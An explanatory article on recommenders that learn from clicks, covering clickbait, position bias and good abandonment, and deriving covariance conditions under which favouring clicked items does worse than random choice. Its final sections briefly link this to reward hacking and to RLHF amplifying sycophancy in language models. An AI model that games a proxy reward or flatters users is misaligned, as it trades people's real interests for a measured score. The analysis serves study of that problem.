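# Clicks as a proxy for user satisfaction, and when a recommender that learns from clicks does worse than random choice

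## What does a recommender that learns from clicks do, and what is it compared with?

A recommender is a system that chooses which item to show a user, such as the top item on a news site's front page or the next video on a video platform. Most recommenders learn from engagement, which is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares. The simplest kind learns only from clicks. It shows users different items, records which ones they click, and shows those items more often.

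Clicks are easy to collect, but few operators want them for their own sake. YouTube, for instance, gives long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the two goals of its system. Clicks are a proxy for such a goal, meaning a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the one that matters. Proxies tend to stop tracking their targets when they are optimised (Goodhart's law), so a recommender that learns from clicks may serve its users better than random choice from the same items, equally well, or worse. Roughly, the outcome depends on whether items with higher click rates also tend to satisfy users more, a condition that can be stated exactly as a covariance.

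### The loop

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a simple recommender that learns from clicks. It treats the choice of article for the main news panel of Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and can find out which one pays best only by playing. Each visit to the page is one round. The recommender uses information about the user and the available articles to pick one article to show. It scores a click as 1 and no click as 0, then updates its selection rule before the next round.

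With clicks scored in this way, an article's expected payoff is its click rate, so an algorithm that maximises its payoff maximises only clicks. The recommender gets feedback only on the article it showed, so it doesn't learn what the user would have done with the others.

Suppose a news page has three items: an explainer on new tax rules, a report on last night's match, and a teaser headline about a celebrity. The recommender initially shows each with probability 1/3. A user sees the teaser and clicks it. One simple rule moves the teaser's probability a tenth of the way towards 1 and shrinks the other two in proportion, which gives 0.40 for the teaser and 0.30 for each of the others. If the next user sees the match report and ignores it, the probabilities stay the same. A rule that makes an item more likely to appear each time a user clicks it is called a click-reinforcing rule. The update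 after the first click would have been the same whether the user enjoyed the celebrity story or closed it in annoyance after five seconds.

A missing click is ambiguous too. In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) point out that a user who did not click an item may never have seen it, and that frequently recommended items can get clicks even from people with little interest in them. Raw click counts are therefore misleading. An item with 100 clicks in 1,000 showings has more clicks than one with 40 in 100, but is only a quarter as likely to be clicked when shown. Li and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting only clicks on the article in the panel's large central position, where visitors could hardly miss it.

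Few large platforms still base their recommendations on clicks alone. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the social network X scores candidate posts by the predicted probabilities of fifteen kinds of behaviour, including clicks, replies, reposts, blocks and reports. This covers more of what users do than clicks alone, but it is still a record of behaviour.

Some platforms also record satisfaction by surveying users. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, answered on a scale of 1 to 5, that appears each day in a random share of viewing sessions. Meta calls the answers extremely sparse and trains a model to extend them to all the other videos and users. The model's inputs are the main system's own predictions of user behaviour. The platform therefore has an estimate of satisfaction for nearly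 every showing, much of it based on behaviour. The basic loop, which is the case to understand first, has no such estimate.

### Click rate, satisfaction and policy

Three quantities describe an item. Its click rate, c, is the probability that a user clicks it when the recommender shows it. Its satisfaction per click, s, is how much a user who clicked gains from it on average. Its satisfaction per showing, v, is the average gain each time the item appears, whether or not the user clicks. If an item that nobody clicks gives nothing, then

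v = c × s.

The table gives invented values for the three news items. Satisfaction runs from −10 to 10, and 0 means the user is as well off as if they had not clicked.

| Item | c | s | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax explainer | 0.10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Match report | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Celebrity teaser | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The recommender can estimate the first column to any desired accuracy by showing each item enough times, but it has no access to the other two. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, note that platforms rarely collect data on what users gain, because it is hard to measure, and that a click reveals little about how much a user values an item. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) divides an item's value into "enrichment" and "temptation" and treats both as unobservable, so a platform has to infer them from data.

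The assumption that an item gives nothing to people who don't click it is sometimes false. A headline that reads "Harbour bridge closed until Monday" delivers most of its value to people who never click it, and a lurid headline can upset people who scroll past. Where this matters, v becomes c × s + (1 − c) × g, where g is the average gain of those who saw the item and did not click. The simpler c × s is enough for the cases here.

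A policy is the set of probabilities with which a recommender shows each item at a given moment. A recommender that learns changes its policy as clicks come in. If a policy shows item i with probability pᵢ, its expected clicks per showing are the sum of pᵢcᵢ over all items, and its expected satisfaction per showing is the sum of pᵢvᵢ. Besbes and colleagues also score each policy separately for engagement and utility in their model.

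The uniform random policy gives every item the same probability. On the three news items, it averages (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40)/3 = 0.23 clicks and (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.20)/3 = 0.53 units of satisfaction per showing. The satisfaction average has to be taken after multiplying each item's click rate by its satisfaction per click. Multiplying the average click rate by the average satisfaction per click would give 0.89, which is far too high because the items people click most in this pool give them the least satisfaction per click.

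Real recommenders have some information about their users, and c, s and v then differ from user to user. Li and colleagues give the example of a teenager who is more likely to click on a story about iPods than on one about retirement plans. The same definitions apply to each user or group of users, and the uniform random policy is the same for all users.

### What counts as satisfaction

"Satisfaction" can mean at least three things, and they can differ. It can mean enjoyment at the time, which watch time partly captures. It can mean the rating a user gives when asked afterwards. Or it can mean that the user, after thinking it over, is glad to have spent the time that way.

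YouTube's own account of its system covers all three. The company added watch time to clicks in 2012 because people were clicking on videos that didn't contain what the title promised. Watch time also had a defect, which the account illustrates with its writer's experience of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube then began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A rating collected soon after the video may still not be a judgement the viewer would stand by a month later.

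Survey wording also matters, because a video can match someone's interests and still be a poor use of their time. Meta asks users to what extent a video matches their interests, but describes its model's output as the probability that the user is satisfied.

From here on, satisfaction means the user's own considered judgement, except where a study measured something else. This is the hardest of the three to observe, but it is the one people appeal to when they complain that a feed has wasted their time. It leaves out effects on other people. YouTube says that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it still does not want to recommend them. Considered judgement would not settle whether to recommend these videos, since the viewer may also endorse them on reflection.

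Whichever meaning is used, the scale needs a fixed zero because v is a product. Doubling every s doubles every v and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but adding a constant to every s can change the ranking. If 2 is added to each satisfaction score in the table, all three items have v = 1.0, and no policy is better than any other. If 4 is added instead, the teaser goes from the worst item to show to the best, at 1.8, ahead of the match report at 1.4 and the explainer at 1.2. Using star ratings of 1 to 5 directly in the formula creates this problem in practice, because it counts every click as a gain, including clicks that users regret, and so biases the comparison towards whatever people click. The natural zero is the point at which the user is indifferent between having clicked and not having clicked.

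### Why the comparison is with random choice

The uniform random policy uses no information about users and never learns. Li and colleagues test this same policy and report the click rate of every other algorithm as a multiple of the random policy's, partly because Yahoo did not want to publish the true rates. Making the same comparison in v would show whether the learning did users any good, which a ratio of click rates cannot show.

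Random choice is a more informative baseline here than the alternatives. Every learner falls short of the best possible policy, which always shows the item with the highest v, so a shortfall against that policy reveals little. A list of the most popular items already depends on clicks, and an editor's selection depends on the editor's judgement, while random choice uses neither. If a recommender has gathered millions of clicks and its expected satisfaction per showing is still below that of random choice, its users would have been better off if it had ignored the clicks and chosen at random. A learner that started from equal probabilities, like the one on the three-item news page, is then also doing worse than when it started.

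Another reason to compare a policy with random choice is that one that does worse favours, on balance, the less satisfying items, rather than merely lacking information about satisfaction. For example, a policy that shows the explainer one time in seven, the match report two times in seven and the teaser four times in seven averages (0.80 + 2 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.20)/7 = 0.40 per showing, against 0.53 for random choice. Shifting each probability away from uniform by the same amount in the opposite direction gives the explainer 11/21, the match report 8/21 and the teaser 2/21. The new policy averages 0.67, which is as far above random choice as the first was below it. The comparison uses expected values because a policy can fall below random choice by chance in a short run.

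Platforms can also choose items at random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) reports on a "random bucket" of Yahoo visitors who were shown randomly chosen articles for ten days in November 2009, which produced about 40 million events. Because every article had the same chance of appearing, the log can replace a live trial of another policy. The analyst goes through the events in order, keeps those in which the policy under test would have picked the article the visitor actually saw, and discards the rest. With about 20 articles in the pool, this keeps roughly one event in twenty, or some two million here. The same procedure could have estimated satisfaction per showing for any policy if the log had included satisfaction scores as well as clicks.

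### The baseline depends on the pool

"Random choice" is undefined until we specify the candidate pool, which is the set of items from which the recommender or the random draw may choose. The better the items in the pool, the harder it is for the recommender to beat random choice.

In the three-item pool, random choice averages 0.53, and the policy that favours the teaser does worse, at 0.40. If we add seven spam items, each with a click rate of 0.05 and a satisfaction per click of −2, and so a v of −0.10, the average for random choice falls to (1.60 − 0.70)/10 = 0.09. A recommender that keeps the old policy and never shows the spam still averages 0.40, which is now more than four times the baseline, though its users see exactly what they saw before. With 97 spam items instead of seven, random choice averages −0.08, which is worse than leaving the slot empty.

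Vetting has the opposite effect. If an editor removes the teaser from the original three, random choice earns 0.70, and the best possible recommender, which always shows the explainer, earns 0.80. Learning can therefore gain at most 0.10 over random choice, and it still has a good deal of room to do worse.

Real pools differ at least as widely. Human editors chose the roughly 20 articles in Yahoo's pool and refreshed the selection every hour, so a random pick was a reasonable article to show a visitor. YouTube chooses from billions of videos, and a uniformly random one would be useless to almost anyone, so beating random choice there is no achievement.

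On a large platform, it usually makes sense to draw the random pick from the shortlist. Systems such as Meta's first retrieve candidates for a user and later rank them, so the final ranking can be compared with a random pick from the candidates that reach it. That pick is much harder to beat than one from the whole catalogue. The test is also slightly different, because the random pick now benefits from the information about the user that the early stage used, and suffers from that stage's errors.

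## Why can a user click on something and be dissatisfied with it?

Users decide whether to click before they have read, watched or heard the item. They can see only its title, its place on the screen, and perhaps a picture and a line of summary. The click rate depends on these, but satisfaction per click depends mostly on what users find after clicking. A high click rate often goes with high satisfaction, since an accurate headline attracts people who will like the article. The two diverge when something other than the content attracts the click, or when users get what they wanted without clicking.

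### Titles that mislead or withhold

Clickbait is a title or thumbnail that draws clicks by exaggerating what the item contains or by withholding the one fact that users want from it. Withholding works through the curiosity gap, the discomfort of knowing just enough about something to notice what is missing. After reading a headline such as "Doctors are begging people to stop eating this fruit", readers have to click to learn which fruit it is. They may click without expecting to enjoy the article, and the answer may be a single word several screens down. An eye-catching headline that describes its article accurately is not clickbait in this sense, even if it draws many clicks.

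The most detailed measurement comes from a laboratory study of mobile news reading, *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Three experts sorted stories from a commercial news feed into high and low quality. Then 32 participants saw lists of 15 stories that mixed the two kinds, balanced so that neither had better positions or more popular topics. Participants clicked on 36.3% of the low-quality stories and 31.4% of the high-quality ones. The study recorded 631 clicks from 1,920 story showings.

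After each click, but before the text appeared, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they expected to like the story. When they left the story, they rated how much they had liked it. The table gives the average ratings, split by how interested each participant was in the story's topic.

| Interest in topic | Low quality: expected | Low quality: after reading | High quality: expected | High quality: after reading |
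|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3.61 | 3.17 | 3.69 | 3.60 |
| Middle | 3.47 | 2.83 | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Highest | 3.49 | 2.99 | 3.90 | 3.81 |

High-quality stories were about as good as participants expected, while low-quality ones fell short by roughly half a point. If we treat 3, the middle of the scale, as indifference and measure satisfaction from there, a click on a low-quality story gave between −0.17 and 0.17 points of satisfaction depending on the topic, or close to zero per showing. A click on a high-quality story gave 0.60 to 0.81 points, or about 0.2 per showing. A recommender that learned only from clicks would have ranked the low-quality stories higher.

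The "expected" columns also show that participants expected less from the low-quality stories they clicked, so being misled about quality doesn't fully explain their clicks. This was especially true on their favourite topics, where low-quality stories clearly got more clicks. The titles seem to have attracted people for some reason other than the expectation of a good read. Outside assessors, asked how strongly each title tempted them to click, gave the low-quality titles 2.16 on a four-point scale and the high-quality titles 1.61. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the experts had already counted exaggerated headlines as a sign of low quality.

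Lu and colleagues also checked a week of logs from October 2017 for the same stories on the live feed. The average click rate was 15.4% for low-quality stories and 8.4% for high-quality ones, a much wider gap than in the laboratory. Unlike the experiment, the live feed did not balance positions and audiences, so placement may explain some of the difference.

### Position and neighbouring items

People look at the top of a list more often than the bottom, so an item in a high position collects clicks that it would not get lower down. This is position bias. A common way to model it is to split the click rate into two factors:

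click rate at position k = (probability that the user looks at position k) × (probability of a click once the user has looked).

Suppose users look at the first slot 80% of the time and the third slot 20% of the time, and that two equally good articles are each clicked by half the people who look at them. The article in the first slot has a click rate of 0.40, and the one in the third has 0.10. A rule that promotes articles for getting clicks and ignores position then keeps the first article on top, where it continues to get four times as many clicks as the equally good article in the third slot.

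If the operator knows how often users look at each slot, it can divide each article's click rate by that frequency. Dividing 0.40 by 0.80 and 0.10 by 0.20 gives 0.50 for both articles. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (Oosterhuis, 2020) groups the existing remedies into two families. One models how users click and uses the model to correct logged data, as in this example. The other randomises the order of the results so that each item sometimes appears in the good positions.

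Neighbouring items also affect whether a user clicks. In the study by Lu and colleagues, participants clicked on 35.1% of stories that came directly after a low-quality story and 29.0% of those that came directly after a high-quality one. After a low-quality story, they clicked on 40.0% of low-quality stories and 31.1% of high-quality ones, but after a high-quality story the rates were nearly equal, at 28.4% and 29.2%. The comparison splits fewer than 1,800 showings into four groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain. If the pattern holds more widely, an item's click rate depends on what else the recommender puts on the page.

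Correcting clicks for an item's position does not correct for clickbait. The correction estimates the probability that a user who has seen the item will click on it, and a misleading title raises that probability.

### Checking, disagreeing and tapping by mistake

People sometimes click on items they never expected to like. They may want to check whether a surprising claim is true, see how bad an article is before arguing with it, or find out what a relative has shared. They may also be tempted into clicking on something they would rather resist. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (Homma, Seki and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier laboratory work which found that people may click on a news article even when they think they dislike it.

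Other clicks are accidents. Homma and colleagues analysed about 3.25 million clicks by 12,000 regular users of Gunosy, a Japanese news app, over two weeks in April 2020. After 28% of the clicks, the user returned to the article list within five seconds. The lengths of visits had one peak near 2 seconds and another near 0.2 seconds. The researchers take 2 seconds to be the time people need to decide whether to read on. A visit of 0.2 seconds is too short to read anything, so many of the visits in that peak were probably mistaken taps.

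Not all short visits are failures. Someone who taps on an article to see a photograph leaves as soon as they have seen it. The researchers sorted users into four groups by what they clicked on, and the typical visit lasted 8 seconds in the group that favoured pop idols and models, 13 in the cookery and lifestyle group, 22 in the entertainment group and 27 in the politics group. When they removed the short visits and sorted everyone again, about 31% of users changed group, which suggests that the short visits contained real information about people's interests. Removing the same number of clicks at random would also have moved some users, so the 31% overstates how much information the short visits contained.

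These figures also show a problem with a common fix, which is to count a click only if the user stays for some minimum time. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) gives 30 seconds as the industry standard for a meaningful click. In all four Gunosy groups, more than half of the typical user's clicks would fail that test, and clicks on pictures and recipes would fail more often than clicks on politics. The test would remove mistaken taps but introduce a bias towards long articles.

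### Satisfaction without a click

Users can also be satisfied without clicking, like people who learn from a headline that the harbour bridge is closed. Search engine researchers call this good abandonment, because a results page often answers the question by itself. Kasangu, Starke and Trattner (2025), in *More of the Same?*, recorded the total time participants spent on a news feed, partly because people take in content without clicking on it.

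A click log records good abandonment as a zero, the same as indifference. This can be enough to reverse a ranking, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an editor can run a match report under a headline that gives the score or one that hides it. When the headline gives the score, 10% of users click and gain 3 units of satisfaction each, while the other 90% gain 1 each from learning the result. Average satisfaction per showing is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. When the headline hides the score, 30% click, but many of them only wanted the result, so their average gain is 1.5. Those who don't click gain nothing. The click rate triples, but satisfaction per showing falls to 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. Hiding the score creates a curiosity gap and also prevents good abandonment, so a recommender that learns from clicks favors the headline that tells users less.

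Measuring the effect requires asking users about items they did not click. Lu and colleagues did this at the end of each reading task, when participants rated every story that had appeared on their screen, clicked or not.

### How much of what people click do they dislike?

According to Maghakian and colleagues, users disliked half of the content they clicked in laboratory studies of online news reading and in Spotify listening sessions. They based this claim on two earlier studies, which measured different things.

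The news study is *Between Clicks and Satisfaction* (2018), by Lu, Zhang and Ma. As in the 2019 study of news quality, participants answered questions before reading, after reading and at the end of the task, so "disliked" reflects their own reports. The paper concludes that clicks do not align with user preference and that people very commonly click on an item and then find it is not what they wanted. However, the share of clicks counted as disliked depends heavily on the cut-off. The 2019 study, which has the same lead author, counts a rating of 3 out of 5 as dislike, although 3 is the neutral answer. If the 2018 figure used the same cut-off, participants were indifferent to some of the disliked half. The average clicked story in the 2019 study scored between 3.3 and 3.6 after reading, which is mildly positive.

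The listening study, *Leveraging Post-click Feedback for Content Recommendations* (Wen, Yang and Estrin, 2019), used data on songs from Spotify and short videos from ByteDance, and did not survey users. It counted an item as positive if the user started and finished it, and as negative if the user started and skipped it. The Spotify data probably came from the public collection of 160 million listening sessions and about 3.7 million tracks that *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan, 2019) describes. Data on that scale can establish how often users skip, but what the skips mean is less clear. A listener may skip a favourite song because it doesn't suit the moment or because they heard it an hour ago. It is therefore safer to conclude that a large share of clicks, perhaps around half in some settings, lead to something the user does not go on to value or finish.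 "About half of clicked content was disliked" is not a fair summary of either study on its own.

Part of the difficulty is that a click either happens or doesn't, while users can be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied. Maghakian and colleagues saw this problem in data from an image recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people. They tried a learner that assumed only two states and took any distinctive response to an image as a sign of satisfaction. Compared with the system already in use, it produced almost exactly the same number of clicks (a ratio of 1.005) and slightly fewer likes (0.949), but about a third more dislikes (1.337, with a 95% interval from 1.141 to 1.557). The log allowed just one response per showing, so a showing that drew a dislike had no recorded click, and the click count missed these bad experiences.

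In a more recent experiment comparing whole feeds, Kasangu and colleagues recruited 200 people online, of whom 166 completed both sessions. In the first session, participants bookmarked articles they liked. Two days later, each got a feed in which either 70% or 30% of the articles resembled their bookmarks. The average number of clicks fell less in the 70% feed, from 5.85 to 5.51, but participants who received it were no more satisfied with the articles they had chosen than the others were.

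The authors call the study preliminary. One of its two satisfaction questions asked whether people looked forward to reading the articles, which is closer to expectation than to considered judgement. The sample may also have been too small to detect a small difference in satisfaction. Even the difference in clicks is borderline. The test of whether the two groups changed differently gives a p-value of 0.045, which the authors treat as an effect in the abstract but describe as not significant in the results section.

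### Random and systematic error

Some causes of misleading clicks affect all items alike and make the differences between them harder to see, while others favour particular items. Oosterhuis makes this distinction when he describes clicks as both noisy and biased.

Mistaken taps are mostly noise. Suppose two articles have true click rates of 0.10 and 0.12. To tell them apart with reasonable confidence (a difference of twice its standard error), a recommender has to show each one about 2,000 times. If 5% of showings end in an accidental tap, whichever article is shown, the observed rates become 0.145 and 0.164. The article with the higher true rate still comes out ahead, but the gap is slightly narrower and each rate fluctuates more, so the recommender needs about 2,900 showings of each. A busy platform has plenty of time and data to make up for this kind of random error.

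Clickbait causes a systematic error because it raises the click rates of some items and not others. More data does not help, since the estimates converge on the wrong ranking. The live logs that Lu and colleagues examined had more than 1,500 interactions for each story, and the low-quality stories were nearly twice as likely to get a click. Good abandonment also causes a systematic error, because it lowers the click rates of items that tell users what they need straight away.

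Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on the recommender. If it assigns positions at random, position bias (users' habit of looking at the top first) helps every item equally often and averages out. If it gives the best positions to the items with the most clicks, that habit gives the items already at the top a lasting advantage. Accidental taps also become systematic when they cluster on items that have large thumbnails or sit next to a button. Randomising positions can correct for the effects of placement in both cases, but not for a misleading title, which stays with the item wherever it appears.

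### The case for clicks

Operators still have good reasons to use clicks. Search services have traditionally paid experts to judge how relevant each document is to each query. Oosterhuis notes that these judgements are slow and expensive to collect, go out of date as users' needs change, and often disagree with what users prefer. For personal recommendations there may be no expert, since nobody else knows what a particular user wants to read. For private material such as email, showing documents to a judge may be unethical. A service with enough active users gets clicks almost for free, and they come from the people it is trying to serve. Explicit ratings also come from those people, but are much rarer. Homma and colleagues cite a joke-sharing app whose users voted on only 2 of every 100 items they opened.

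Clicks can also carry information about satisfaction. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014) analyses experiments in which users saw a list of stories, could open any of them and could vote for those they liked. The paper estimates how appealing each story was to people who saw it in the list, and compares this with the probability that people who opened the full story voted for it. The correlation was 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in votes. Stories in the lowest quarter for appeal were also less likely to get clicks. Appeal is therefore far from a precise measure of satisfaction, but it would be useful to a recommender that had nothing else.

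*Multi-Faceted Ranking of News Articles using Post-Read Actions* (2012) compared articles' click rates with their rates of post-read actions, such as sharing and commenting. The correlations were very low, even among articles in the same category. Sharing and commenting are only weak signs of satisfaction, though, since people share articles that anger them and say nothing about many that they enjoy.

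Clicks can still be useful when click rate and satisfaction per click are uncorrelated. Satisfaction per showing is click rate times satisfaction per click, so if people benefit from the average click, and benefit about as much from clicking popular items as unpopular ones, items with higher click rates produce more satisfaction each time they are shown. Clicks become harmful only when satisfaction per click falls steeply enough as click rate rises, as it did for the low-quality news stories.

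## When does favouring clicked items do worse than random choice?

Satisfaction per showing is v = c × s, where c is the click rate and s is satisfaction per click. If one item has twice the click rate of another but gives half as much satisfaction per click, the two have the same v. If it gives less than half, it is the worse item to show. In a pool where v falls with every increase in click rate, any policy that favours clicked items does worse than random choice.

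In most pools, some popular items satisfy people and others don't. Whether clicks help then depends on averages over the pool and on how strongly the policy favours the items with the highest click rates. The calculations below hold the items and users fixed, so c and v stay the same whatever the recommender shows. They also assume at first that the recommender has the exact click rate of every item.

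### Showing items in proportion to their click rates

A mild way to favour clicked items is to show each item in proportion to its click rate, so an item with twice the click rate appears twice as often. A recommender learns this click-proportional policy if it shows items at random for a while, then copies the mix of items among the showings that were clicked.

Suppose the pool has n items, and write mean(c) and mean(v) for the plain averages over the pool. These are also the clicks and satisfaction per showing of the uniform random policy. The click-proportional policy shows item i with probability cᵢ / (n × mean(c)), so its expected satisfaction per showing is

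Σ cᵢvᵢ / (n × mean(c)) = mean(cv) / mean(c).

The covariance of c and v is Cov(c, v) = mean(cv) − mean(c) × mean(v). It is positive when items with above-average click rates tend to have above-average v, and negative when they tend to have below-average v. Substituting it into the previous line gives

satisfaction per showing = mean(v) + Cov(c, v) / mean(c).

The first term is the value of random choice, and mean(c) is positive as long as anyone clicks on anything. So the click-proportional policy does worse than random choice exactly when the covariance is negative.

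On the three-item news page, this policy shows the celebrity teaser four times in seven and averages 0.40 per showing, against 0.53 for random choice. The covariance is 0.093 − 0.233 × 0.533 = −0.031. Dividing it by the average click rate of 0.233 gives −0.13, which is the drop from random choice.

The derivation here follows directly from the definitions, but equivalent results exist in print. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies a way of training AI systems that collects many attempts at a task, keeps the successful ones and imitates the choices in them. Sometimes the test of success is only a proxy for the real goal, as a click is for user satisfaction. For the simplest case, where each attempt is a single choice, Russo proves that imitation changes performance on the real goal by the covariance between the proxy and the real goal, divided by the average rate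 of proxy success.

The formula is part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Natural selection. VI* (2013) gives a version in which selection changes the average value of a trait, such as height, by the covariance of the trait with fitness, divided by average fitness. Here, click rate corresponds to fitness, and satisfaction per showing corresponds to the trait. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation and then takes fitness itself as the trait. The covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative, so the click-proportional policy always gets at least as many clicks as random choice, even if it lowers satisfaction.

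The formula also gives the size of the effect. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the change in satisfaction equals

(correlation of c and v) × (standard deviation of v) × (standard deviation of c / mean(c)).

The last factor measures how much click rates vary relative to their average. When it is small, the policy is almost uniform and can't do much better or worse than random choice. Russo gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

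Click rates were also close together in the news-quality experiment by Lu and colleagues, at 36.3% for low-quality stories and 31.4% for high-quality ones. Average satisfaction per showing was about 0 for low-quality stories and about 0.2 for high-quality ones. With equal numbers of each, random choice would give an average satisfaction of 0.10, and the click-proportional policy about 0.093. The covariance between clicks and satisfaction is negative, but users lose only about 7% of the satisfaction they would get from random choice.

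### Showing only the most-clicked item

The click-maximising policy shows only the item with the highest click rate, so it earns that item's v. It does worse than random choice exactly when that v is below the pool's average. In the example based on Lu and colleagues' figures, a policy that showed only low-quality stories would earn about zero, losing the whole 0.10.

Both conditions are special cases of one identity. If a policy shows item i with probability pᵢ, its gain over random choice is

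Σ pᵢvᵢ − mean(v) = n × Cov(p, v).

Any policy, whether or not it learns from clicks, does worse than random choice exactly when it tends to give higher probabilities to less satisfying items. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves a more general version, in which the starting policy does not have to be uniform.

The covariance condition and the top-item condition always agree when there are two items, but they can differ when there are three or more, as two invented pools show. The units of satisfaction are arbitrary, so dividing every v by ten would not change any comparison.

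| Item | c | v in first pool | v in second pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 0.3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 0.4 | 8 | 1 |
| E | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |

The three policies earn the following satisfaction per showing.

| Policy | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Click-proportional | 4.6 | 4.93 |
| Click-maximising | 2 | 8 |

In the first pool, satisfaction rises with click rate from A to D, but the most-clicked item is poor, as clickbait might be. The covariance is 0.12, so the click-proportional policy beats random choice by 0.12/0.3 = 0.4, while the click-maximising policy does much worse than random choice. In the second pool, satisfaction falls from A to D, but the most-clicked item is one of the best. The covariance is −0.14, so the click-proportional policy does worse than random choice, while the click-maximising policy does better.

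The click rates are the same in both pools, so a recommender could not identify its pool from clicks alone, even with a perfect record of them. It therefore could not determine which of the three policies was best for its users.

### Policies in between

Many policies favour clicks more than random choice does but less than the click-maximising policy does. One family shows each item with probability proportional to exp(ηc), where c is the item's click rate and η (eta) sets how strongly the policy favours clicks. At η = 0, every item is equally likely to be shown. At η = 10, an item with a click rate 0.1 higher than another's appears about 2.7 times as often. As η grows without limit, the policy approaches the click-maximising one.

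A small increase in η changes the probability of item i at the rate pᵢ(cᵢ − C), where C is the policy's current average click rate. Items with above-average click rates gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by vᵢ and adding up over the items gives

rate of change of average v = Σ pᵢ(cᵢ − C)vᵢ = Cov(c, v) under the current policy.

This covariance weights each item by how often the policy shows it, whereas the earlier one weighted all items equally. Its sign can change as η grows, because items that the policy has almost stopped showing have little weight.

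*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves the same formula for language models trained on human feedback. It also proves that a positive covariance at the start guarantees an increase when η is small enough. The first pool shows that this guarantee can fail when η is large.

| η | Showings that go to item E | Average c | Average v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.30 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.36 | 4.39 |
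| 6.5 | 50% | 0.41 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 64% | 0.45 | 3.80 |
| 20 | 86% | 0.48 | 2.77 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Average satisfaction peaks near 4.39 when η is about 3 and falls back to the level of random choice near η = 6.5. Up to the peak, moving showings from A and B to D raises average satisfaction more than moving them to E lowers it. Beyond the peak, the loss is larger than the gain, and once η passes about 5.7, showings also move from D to E.

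Average clicks rise throughout, because replacing v with c in the formula turns the covariance into a variance, which is never negative. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states more generally that the proxy improves while the true value stalls or falls over any range where the proxy's covariance is positive and the true value's is not. An operator who watched only clicks would see steady improvement and no sign of the peak in true value.

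In the second pool, by contrast, average satisfaction first falls, from 5.4 to about 5.18 near η = 3, and gets back above 5.4 only when η passes about 6.5. An operator who tried a mild preference for clicked items in that pool and surveyed users would find that it lowered satisfaction. The natural conclusion would be to stop using clicks, even though the click-maximising policy would have been far better than random choice.

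How much a policy earns depends on the top item's share of showings and on how the policy divides the rest. In the first pool, the click-proportional policy also gives item E a third of the showings, yet it earns 4.6, more than any policy in the exponential family. It shows the worst item, A, 7% of the time, compared with 10% at η = 3.

Cases in which clicks rise and satisfaction falls are hard to rule out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that if a system may use any random mix of actions, a proxy can rise while the true measure falls, unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

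### Why random error alone is not enough

So far the recommender has known the click rates exactly, and they differed from satisfaction in fixed ways. Suppose instead that each item's score is its v plus a random error, and the recommender shows the item with the highest score. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, this rule cannot do worse on average than random choice, however large the errors are.

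The proof relies on swapping errors. Suppose that, for some set of errors, the worse of any two items (the one with the lower v) gets the highest score in the pool. Its error must then be the larger of the two. If we swap the two items' errors and leave the rest unchanged, the better item has both the higher v and the larger error, so it scores at least as high as the worse item did and higher than everything else in the pool.

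All the errors follow the same distribution, so the exchanged set is as likely as the original. Each set of errors that makes the worse item win therefore has an equally likely counterpart that makes the better item win. This means an item with a higher v is at least as likely to be selected as one with a lower v. The covariance between the selection probabilities and v is then at least zero, so by the identity above the rule earns at least mean(v).

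Large errors shrink the advantage over random choice. With two items and normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is ten times the difference in v, the recommender picks the better item only about 53% of the time.

This argument agrees with published work on selection with noisy scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) finds that, under its assumptions, the best-scoring candidate's expected true advantage is a fixed fraction of its measured advantage. If real differences account for a quarter of the variance in scores, an item that scores 4 points above the average is really about 1 point above it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reaches a similar result for a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise. In both models, noise shrinks the expected gain towards zero but doesn't make it negative.

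The guarantee covers the average over all selections, so a particular score can still be misleading. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that for some error distributions, the expected true value falls as the score rises through part of its range. An extremely high score may then indicate a large error more than a good item. The swapping argument still holds because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

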